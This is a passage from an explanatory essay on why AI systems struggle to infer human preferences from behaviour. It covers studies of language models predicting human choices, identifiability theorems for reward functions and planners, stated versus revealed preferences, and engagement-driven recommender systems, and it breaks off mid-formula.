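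One likely cause is post-training, which is meant to turn a model that predicts text into a helpful and correct assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used data from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments to compare models before and after this step. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people, and training for reasoning had the largest effect. The average effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models, but for models trained to follow instructions it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

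How well a model predicts people also depends on the kind of decision. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. But in one-round games and choices between lotteries, the post-trained model was more often the better predictor. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people stay closer to the textbook answer in simple decisions, but retaliate and hold grudges once they have a history with an opponent. The study did not test temptation directly.

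Other researchers have studied what language models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave risky choices to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with maximising the average payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. The gap may be unusually wide because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, on which people seem especially likely not to maximise the average payoff. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that, across a wide range of economic tasks, larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences but often more rational in tasks about beliefs.

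A model can also make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Cues such as describing a purchase as a treat or an upgrade made the models more likely to pick the premium version, as they do with people. The paper tested the theory that such cues make people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A model that reproduces people's choices for different reasons may stop doing so when prices change, which is when an AI would most need to know what the person cares about.

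Post-training can also make models better at predicting people's choices. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices, and found that the extra training improved its predictions even in experiments unlike those it had trained on. A developer could use a model like Centaur to predict what users will do and a separate one to talk to them.

### Time preferences of the language model itself

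Language models may also have biases about time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people, on a standard questionnaire about sooner and later sums of money. If these are daily rates, as is usual for this questionnaire, a reward loses half its value for a person when it is about 77 days away, and for the models only when it is more than 200 days away. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

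They also tested whether models take deadlines into account. One option paid $20,000 in six months and the other at least $100,000 in ten years, but the money had to arrive within one to five years. The small model they studied most closely chose the payment that would come too late about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. These leading models can evidently reason about time, but this doesn't show that they can predict how impatient people are.

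Studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models at the patient end of the range. Several even preferred a later reward to an equal one sooner. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models discounted the future more steeply than people do. So a developer can't correct for the bias with one fixed adjustment.

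Suppose someone takes $70 today instead of $100 in 60 days. If their daily discount rate is 0.013, the later payment is worth about $56 to them, so taking the $70 is an ordinary choice. At a rate of 0.004, it would be worth about $81, and an AI that assumed this rate might conclude that the person urgently needed cash and offer them a loan. It is still uncertain whether language models apply their own discount rates to people in this way. In Liu and colleagues' gambles, though, GPT-4o followed the payoff rule almost as closely when simulating a person's choice (0.90) as when predicting one (0.94).

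## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Behaviour alone never quite reveals a person's true reward function, however long an AI watches her and in however many situations. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Because behaviour falls short of this, more of it cannot fully resolve a developer's worry about assuming the wrong discount rate, or the wrong planner (the model of how she decides) altogether. How much this limit matters depends on what the AI already knows about the planner.

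### When the planner is known

Some ambiguity remains even if the AI knows exactly how a person decides. Suppose a commuter who doesn't discount the future gains 10 points whenever she enters the town and loses 10 whenever she leaves it. Every route from her house to her office earns the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how she drives, and nobody watching her could tell that it exists.

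*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result for people who are noisily rational and discount exponentially at a known rate γ. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s. Two reward functions r and r′ produce the same behaviour if

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows action a. Researchers call this potential shaping. In the commuter's case, Φ is 10 in town and 0 elsewhere. No amount of data reveals Φ, but usually nobody needs it, because all the reward functions that fit her driving recommend the same route.

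The ambiguity can matter more when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely varied it. Economists wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax but had little past behaviour to extrapolate from, so they estimated what car owners want and calculated what they would do under the new tax. An AI assistant meant to help people do things they have not managed on their own is in a similar position.

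### Every want fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an AI can infer when it doesn't know the planner. They take the easiest case, in which the AI already knows the person's entire policy. It can predict what the person will do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

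The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy π. Because p produces π whatever the reward function is, the smoker's behaviour is compatible with wanting to smoke, wanting to abstain, or wanting only to collect stamps.

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, which fit any behaviour but which nobody would accept as an account of a person.

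| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same things whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and smokes by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants each cigarette and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they do and always chooses the worst option |

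A fourth pair is more troubling because it looks less artificial. A sensible account of the smoker might combine a planner p with a reward function R, so that the smoker wants to abstain but often gives in. The reversed planner, −p, treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed planner and reversed rewards together predict exactly the same behaviour. On this reversed account, the smoker wants cigarettes, illness and an early death, but is so bad at pursuing them that they often fail to get them.

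Asking the smoker does not get around the theorem, because answering a question is also behaviour. All four pairs predict that the smoker will say "I want to quit" when asked. The AI can treat the statement as evidence only if it assumes that what people say is related to what they want.

The same gap makes it hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. Suppose an AI shows someone a manipulative advert and she buys the product. She may be rational and want the product when she has seen the advert. Or her preferences may be unchanged, and the advert may have stopped her from acting on them. Both explanations fit what she does with and without the advert.

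An AI that acts on the wrong account of human preferences can do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to argue that the AI can never be sure of avoiding half of the worst possible loss, because behaviour rules out neither a reward function R nor its negative, −R. A short calculation makes this plausible. Let D be the gap between the best and worst results possible under R. If the AI's actions fall short of the best result by x under R, they fall short by D − x under −R, since the best and worst results swap places. At least one of these shortfalls is D/2 or more.

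### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

A program can turn the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the person's behaviour into the person's policy in one step, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more short steps turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, the greedy pair needs only a rule that gives 1 for what the policy does and 0 for everything else. If these steps take at most c bits of code, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a planner and its rewards is also a short step, so a sensible pair and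 its reverse differ in length by at most c bits.

This much is proved for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the steps really are short. Without this condition, someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of a person is written as "0" and all the others are enormously long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivially simple part.

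Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this without proving it. A sensible account would have to specify each bias precisely, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and judgements about that differ between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. They add that people have looked for a simple recipe for centuries without finding one. A formal proof would need a definition of "sensible", and finding that definition would already solve most of the problem.

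The conjecture is plausible, but if a person's brain really does calculate actions from wants, the shortest description of her behaviour may do the same. The sensible account would then be about as short as any other. Small differences in length would also matter, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves the probability for every extra bit. An account 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely, yet 20 bits could easily fall within c.

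This objection weakens the case against simplicity, but it doesn't show that simplicity favours the right answer. The reversed pair is particularly difficult because a program that maximises rewards isn't clearly shorter than one that minimises costs. Whether the smoker's wants or their opposites come out a few bits simpler may therefore depend on a sign convention.

### What a normative assumption adds

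To choose among the pairs, the AI needs some premise about what counts as a mistake or a real want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Its place in the calculation is easy to see:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners, so to work out how well a reward function explains the policy, the AI needs P(p), the probability of each planner before it sees any behaviour. The AI cannot learn these probabilities from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that a description of how things are does not imply how they ought to be without a further premise.

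Noisy rationality is a very strong normative assumption because it implies that people want whatever they habitually do. Weaker assumptions may be enough. A developer could assume that when a calm person asks for help avoiding something, doing it later is probably a mistake. That would count against the reversed account of a smoker who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes. Shah and colleagues made a different kind of assumption when they told their program what people wanted in some of the tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions will let an AI learn the rest from data.

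Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they did not learn from observation alone. This is their reply to the objection that people infer one another's wants from behaviour alone every day, and tend to agree. For example, people who see a woman pat her pockets in front of a locked door assume she wants to get in.

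This reply explains why people agree, but they may all be making the same mistake. Liu and colleagues' work on language models suggests that people assume others are more rational than they are. Still, an AI that adopted ordinary human assumptions would avoid the degenerate pairs and the reversed one, which make up most of the problem the theorem raises.

Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision might also help identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his may be stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Either motive could lead to the same call. If her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards and she calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner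 and she calls when it is below half, she wants to flatter him. But researchers would first have to identify which brain activity represents "chance of winning", and that takes further assumptions.

### Two people at the gym

Most of these difficulties arise because the AI doesn't know the planner. Skalse and Abate show that a serious difficulty remains for people who discount hyperbolically, even when the AI knows precisely how they discount and whether they are naive or sophisticated.

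Two naive people face the choices in the earlier gym example, with the same discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and a reward of 0 for going home. The first also has the other rewards from that example. The second enjoys joining things, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no later benefit from it.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
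| Reward from the later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged at the front desk | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | +1 + 0 = +1 |
| Value of exercising, judged in the changing room | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 |
| Undiscounted total for buying and exercising | −1 − 16 + 30 = +13 | +1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Undiscounted total for buying and going home | −1 | +1 |

At the front desk, the second person already expects to go home after joining, so only the pleasure of joining counts. Buying is worth +1 to both people, and exercising is worth −1 to both when the time comes. They therefore behave identically, however much random error there is. With a rationality parameter of 1, each buys a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises 27% of the time.

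Without discounting, the first person should exercise and the second should go home from the changing room. An assistant that nags members to work out would help the first person and only annoy the second, but it could not tell from any record of their visits which one it was dealing with.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They study tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps and people who are noisily rational about their naive or sophisticated plans. Unlimited data determine how much better one action seems than another in each situation, judged at that moment. They do not determine how good the situation itself is. Formally, if Q(s, a) is the value that the person places on action a in situation s, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

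Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ. For any Φ there is a reward function that fits, and one can find it by starting at the last step and working backwards. In the gym, Φ is 30 at the final stage, where the only thing left to do is enjoy the benefit, and 0 elsewhere.

With exponential discounting, shifts of this kind are harmless, as they were for the commuter. They can be harmful when the AI uses the inferred rewards with a different discount function, for example to work out what a time-consistent version of the person would do. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two functions treat a delay of one step differently, for any true reward function there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different answer. This holds in every task where some action affects the chance of reaching some later situation, which includes almost all tasks of interest. If the functions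 agree about the first step but differ later, the ambiguity still arises in some tasks.

The problem remains if the first person is sophisticated. She wouldn't join, because she would foresee going home. Someone who dislikes joining (−1), dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from exercise wouldn't join either, but for that person staying away is the right choice.

These theorems concern behaviour in a single environment, and changing the environment can reveal more about people's preferences. Suppose the front desk offers each naive person a choice between a membership with a workout that she cannot cancel and one without any workout. At the desk, the first person values these options at +1 and −1 and books the workout, while the second values them at +0.5 and +1 and doesn't. This choice reveals their plans, whereas a fine of 2 for skipping the workout would not, because both would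 exercise to avoid it. The first person's booking conflicts with what she does when she is free to leave, a kind of reversal that Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for. The AI would still need a normative assumption to favour her plan over what she does when free to leave.

Economists have found a similar problem in data on when people finish tasks. Someone who puts off a tax return may be present-biased, or may be waiting for a day when the work is easier. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) supposes that a researcher knows the exact probability that a person finishes on each day. Unless the researcher also makes assumptions about the costs and benefits, these probabilities are compatible with any degree of present bias and any degree of self-awareness. Published estimates from such data can depend heavily on what researchers assume about costs they cannot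 see.

### Asking people what they want

If people can describe what they want, an AI may not need to infer it from their behaviour. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment. A final sample of 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Afterwards they made 13 similar choices themselves, which served as the test. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, and another the written instructions.

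| What the AI received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. The third row of the table suggests that the information can be put into words, but that people have trouble doing so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

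Instructions did worst for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational gambling. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one copy did better, 56% picked that copy to act for them, which is not reliably better than chance.

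These results show that people's earlier choices predict their later choices slightly better than their instructions do. Ellis and Huang treat the later choices as the truth about what people want, which is reasonable for lotteries, where temptation plays little part. Later choices would be a bad test of what the smoker wants. A month of cigarette receipts would predict tomorrow's purchases better than the smoker's written request for help to quit, so the test would favour the AI that buys the cigarettes. Ellis and Huang leave present bias to future work.

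Ellis and Huang gave a third copy both kinds of information. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. They suggest that the two companies' training methods explain the difference. Developers may therefore be deciding, perhaps unintentionally, whether their models should give more weight to what people say or what they do.

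### Timing people's answers

How long someone takes to choose may show how strongly they prefer what they chose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to solve a problem with RLHF, in which many anonymous raters with different tastes compare answers. The raters' choices alone show how many people prefer A to B, but not the average strength of preference, which a developer needs to work out which answer gives people more satisfaction overall.

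The method relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence for A and B builds up unevenly in a person's mind, drifting towards the better option at a speed v, which is the difference in utility between them. She chooses as soon as the balance reaches b in favour of A or −b in favour of B. The model implies that

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

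The first formula is noisy rationality with a rationality parameter of 2b, so choices alone still cannot separate a person's caution from the strength of her preference. Adding response times makes this possible, because a stronger preference produces a faster answer.

Suppose b = 1, 60% of raters prefer A with v = 1, and 40% prefer B with v = −3. About 53% of the choices will be for A, although the average preference is −0.6, which favours B. A would also get about 53% of the choices if every rater preferred it very slightly (v = 0.06). Response times distinguish the two groups. In the divided group, raters who prefer A take 0.76 units of time on average and those who prefer B take 0.33, whereas in the nearly indifferent group the average is about 1.

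Echenique and colleagues first estimate b from the pattern of very fast answers. They then use each answer and its response time to estimate that rater's v. These estimates are very rough for any one person but right on average. They prove that the mean of the estimates approaches the true average preference, even if each rater answers only once.

A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The method's estimates had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the individuals' preferences (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The improvement is small, and that average came from fitting a noisy-rationality model to each person's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an average without knowing who gave which answer, but not that the average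 matches what people want on reflection.

The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so it may mistake a careful person for an indifferent one. Short-term desires pose a worse problem, because response times measure how strongly a person is drawn to something at the moment of choice, whether or not they approve of the desire. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette without hesitating would appear to want it very much, while one who hesitates for a minute before refusing would appear hardly to care.

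### Testing people with failures

Biechy, Li and colleagues propose in *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) that the AI should intervene and see how people react. They study people who misjudge the results of their own choices. For example, someone might follow one of four financial tipsters each week. She forms a belief about how often each one is right, imagines a plausible success rate for each based on that belief, and follows the tipster whose imagined rate is highest. The AI sees whom she follows but not how the tips turn out.

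Suppose a person choosing among four tipsters recognises a good tip as good 75% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 15% of the time. If the tipsters are really right 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, they will seem to her to be right 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased person whose tipsters really had the second set of success rates would behave exactly as she does. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish the two people by their choices, however many there are. In simulations, several classification methods were right half the time, no better than guessing.

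Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. The more she trusts a tipster, the more readily she counts his failures as successes. To detect this, the AI makes a trusted option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to identify the bias with about 95% accuracy when the AI also dictated the choices, and 27 when people chose freely.

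Biechy and colleagues prove that watching is useless for a fixed bias and that intervening works for a strong confirmation bias. Their conclusion that robust alignment requires interventions like these goes further than their proofs. Whether watching alone could detect confirmation bias remains open. Forced failures also reveal nothing about a person with a fixed bias who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success.

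The test has not been tried on people, and Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive most users away. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and allow only low-stakes tests that the person consents to and whose evidence she can check. The test also assumes that everyone wants good tips and that only a bias could keep someone loyal to a bad tipster, but a person may knowingly follow bad tips because the tipster is her brother.

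## Recommender systems that learn from engagement

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or songs a person sees next, rely on revealed preference on a large scale. They learn mainly from engagement, which includes what people click on, how long they watch, and what they like, share or reply to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

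### Why a longer session can be a worse one

Kleinberg and colleagues use their model of the impulsive and long-run selves to show how this can go wrong. Suppose a woman scrolls through a feed one item at a time. While she is interested, each item is worth v on average to her long-run self, and looking at it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. With probability p, an item also appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one automatically, like the party guest with the chips. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

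Her session has two phases. In the first, she wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. The chance that this phase includes at least one item is p, the chance that it includes at least two is p², and so on, so its average length is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). Each of these items costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

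expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her long-run self foresees all this, so she opens the app only if her expected utility is above zero. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, with W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
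| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | – | – | 0 | 0 (she quits, because a visit would be worth −0.5) |

The platform measures only session length. As p rises, sessions get longer until she abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no benefit from them, which is p ≈ 0.71 in this example.

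Now suppose her average session grows from 5 items to 6 after a change to the feed. The new content may be more moreish (p = 0.5), in which case her utility has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5. Or it may hold her interest for longer (p = 0 and q = 5/6), in which case her utility has risen to 3. Because the average length is the same in both cases, even a platform that cared only about her welfare could not use it to distinguish them, and neither could a browser extension that re-ranked the feed for her benefit.

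The platform could separate those two cases by looking at the full distribution of session lengths, not just the average. But it still couldn't detect a swap of p and q, because a session's length is the sum of the two phases, and the distribution of that sum is the same whichever phase is longer. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, she wants five of the six items in an average session, while with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, she wants only two of the six and would visit only if the content were worth more than 3 per item.

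Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, since gripping content is often more enjoyable. If each item's value in the example were 1.5 + p, her utility would peak at about 4.0 when p is 0.55. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.87, where sessions last almost 12 items and her utility has fallen to zero. Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. If a platform replaces short instructional videos with a padded series, so that v falls to 1.2 and q rises to 0.9, sessions double to 10 items while utility falls from 2.5 to 2.

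Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that could help. The platform could survey people after sessions of different lengths. It could also count its visitors, because people with better things to do (a higher W) are the first to stop visiting when content becomes more moreish. In the example, anyone with W below 1.5 visits when p = 0, but only people with W below about 1.02 visit when p = 0.7. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign. Or the platform could put a break in the feed. People who are still interested will carry on afterwards, while those who have had enough will probably leave. This is the kind of intervention Biechy and colleagues called for, though much gentler than a run of failures. The platform still has to assume that breaks interrupt impulses, because its data alone can't establish that.

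### Steering the algorithm by refusing

Users can also try to teach the algorithm what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how patient they need to be. In one example, a woman opens a music app at work for calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs would keep her listening for longer but distract her. Her long-run self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she then listens.

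The algorithm maximises listening time. It starts with an estimate of how common each type of listener is, and updates this estimate each time the listener accepts or refuses a recommendation. Suppose she listens twice as long when she accepts the singer's songs as when she accepts calm music. Offering calm music then yields more listening time only if she accepts the singer's songs less than half the time.

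When enough listeners share her tastes, the algorithm offers calm music from the start, because it has learned that such listeners turn the singer down. When her type is too rare to sway it, the algorithm offers the singer first. She can accept and get a reward of r(a) at every step. Or she can refuse, get nothing this time, and get r(b) at every step afterwards, since people who prefer the singer never refuse and her refusal therefore gives her away. If she discounts each further step by γ, accepting is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing pays if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali restates this in terms of her horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account:

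1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she needs a horizon of more than 5 steps to turn the singer down. If the singer is worth 9.5, she needs more than 20. With a shorter horizon, she accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm gets no evidence that she prefers calm music.

Shirali calls the required horizon the burden of alignment. In this game, at least, listeners who would lose more by giving in need a shorter horizon, so the worst mismatches are the easiest to correct. The listener who needs a horizon of 20 steps loses only 5% of her reward by giving in, while someone who values the singer at 2 needs a horizon of just 1.25 steps.

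A button that signals disinterest at a small cost, such as one extra click, makes steering easier. Without it, she has to give up the singer's songs completely to reveal her type. With it, she can press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time. She can't accept more often than that, because the singer would then bring in more listening time than calm music and the algorithm would have no reason to respond to the button. If the click costs c, and L is the time calm music holds her divided by the time the singer does, the required horizon becomes

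(r(b) − L × r(a) + c)/(r(b) − r(a))

With L = 1/2 and a negligible cost, 5 steps fall to 3, and 20 fall to 10.5.

Shirali's listener discounts exponentially, so she never puts off a refusal she has decided on. A naive listener with present bias might put it off forever. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 8, and β is 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards in the meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang. Refusing today instead of tomorrow means giving up 8 now to gain 10 tomorrow, which feels like 7.5 at most, so tomorrow always seems the better day to refuse, as it did to the writer with the unfinished paper. With the button, she gives up 4 now to gain 6 tomorrow, which feels like 4.5 at most, so she presses it today if she is otherwise patient enough. The button may therefore matter more for people with present bias than for the listener in Shirali's proofs.

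The game assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users may find it harder to steer the algorithm. According to Milli and colleagues, earlier studies found that people often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even when a platform gives them controls for it.

### How much use people would cut in advance

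In March 2026, the decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The model of the two selves shows that overuse can also arise without that intention, but it doesn't show how common overuse is. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured this. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

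For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day (8%) less on the apps than the control group. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, which weakens when people use them less.

Other participants could set a daily limit for each app. A limit took effect the following day, and the phone blocked the app once the time ran out. They weren't paid to set limits, but 89% did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

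The one-day delay makes this good evidence of a preference reversal. People chose the limit when the temptation was a day away, and without the limit they would have used the apps for longer than they planned. Demand for commitment was also much stronger than in Cofone's voucher experiment, perhaps because people are more aware of a temptation they face every day.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that people would use social media 48 minutes (31%) less a day without self-control problems. This figure is less certain than the 16%, which they measured directly. It also rests on the normative assumption that the plans people make in advance are the right standard. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, the estimate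 rose when they reweighted the sample to match the US population, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

People varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that discounted everyone's engagement by a third would therefore overcorrect for some users and undercorrect for others. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the experiment, reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems, so the platform couldn't rely on users to report how much they are affected.

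Users still benefit from the platforms despite overusing them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of the total benefit to users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform. The group paid to cut back improved by only 0.09 standard deviations on an overall measure of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

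### What people say about their feeds

Time limits show that people want to use an app less, but they don't show which posts people would rather see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

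Overall, readers slightly preferred the system's selection to the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The system's political tweets were much angrier, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers with a worse opinion of their opponents.

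These results suggest that engagement carries some information about what people want, since the system did no worse overall than a chronological feed and did badly mainly on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site, which on the revealed-preference view means that they like it better. The gain of 0.06 standard deviations in these results supports that conclusion only weakly.

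Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on people's answers would look like. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they left out tweets from the other side. They contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about the same amount towards the other side. People may therefore want a one-sided feed on reflection as well as on impulse. However, each feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, which may have included few civil ones from opponents.

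*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at people's general values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and asked them how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify which of these values each post in the participants' feeds expressed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

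Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with theirs (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The study also suggests a reason. The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its system gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who keeps arguing with posts she hates may therefore be shown more of them. This failure differs from the one in the two-selves model, because she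 may have thought carefully about every reply. The error lies in treating her replies as evidence that she wants to see similar posts.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation experimentally. They also have little data on replies. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded from 149 people, only 6.8% (about 65) were replies. The finding that the ranked feed conflicts with people's values is based on far more data.

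### Return visits as a signal

Engagement within a session mixes impulse and value, but the decision to come back may be more deliberate. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring what people value from when they return. They assume that every session makes another visit more likely in two ways. The pull of moreish content fades fast, and the pull of valuable content fades slowly. If t′ stands for the time of each past visit, the rate of visits at time t is

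rate(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

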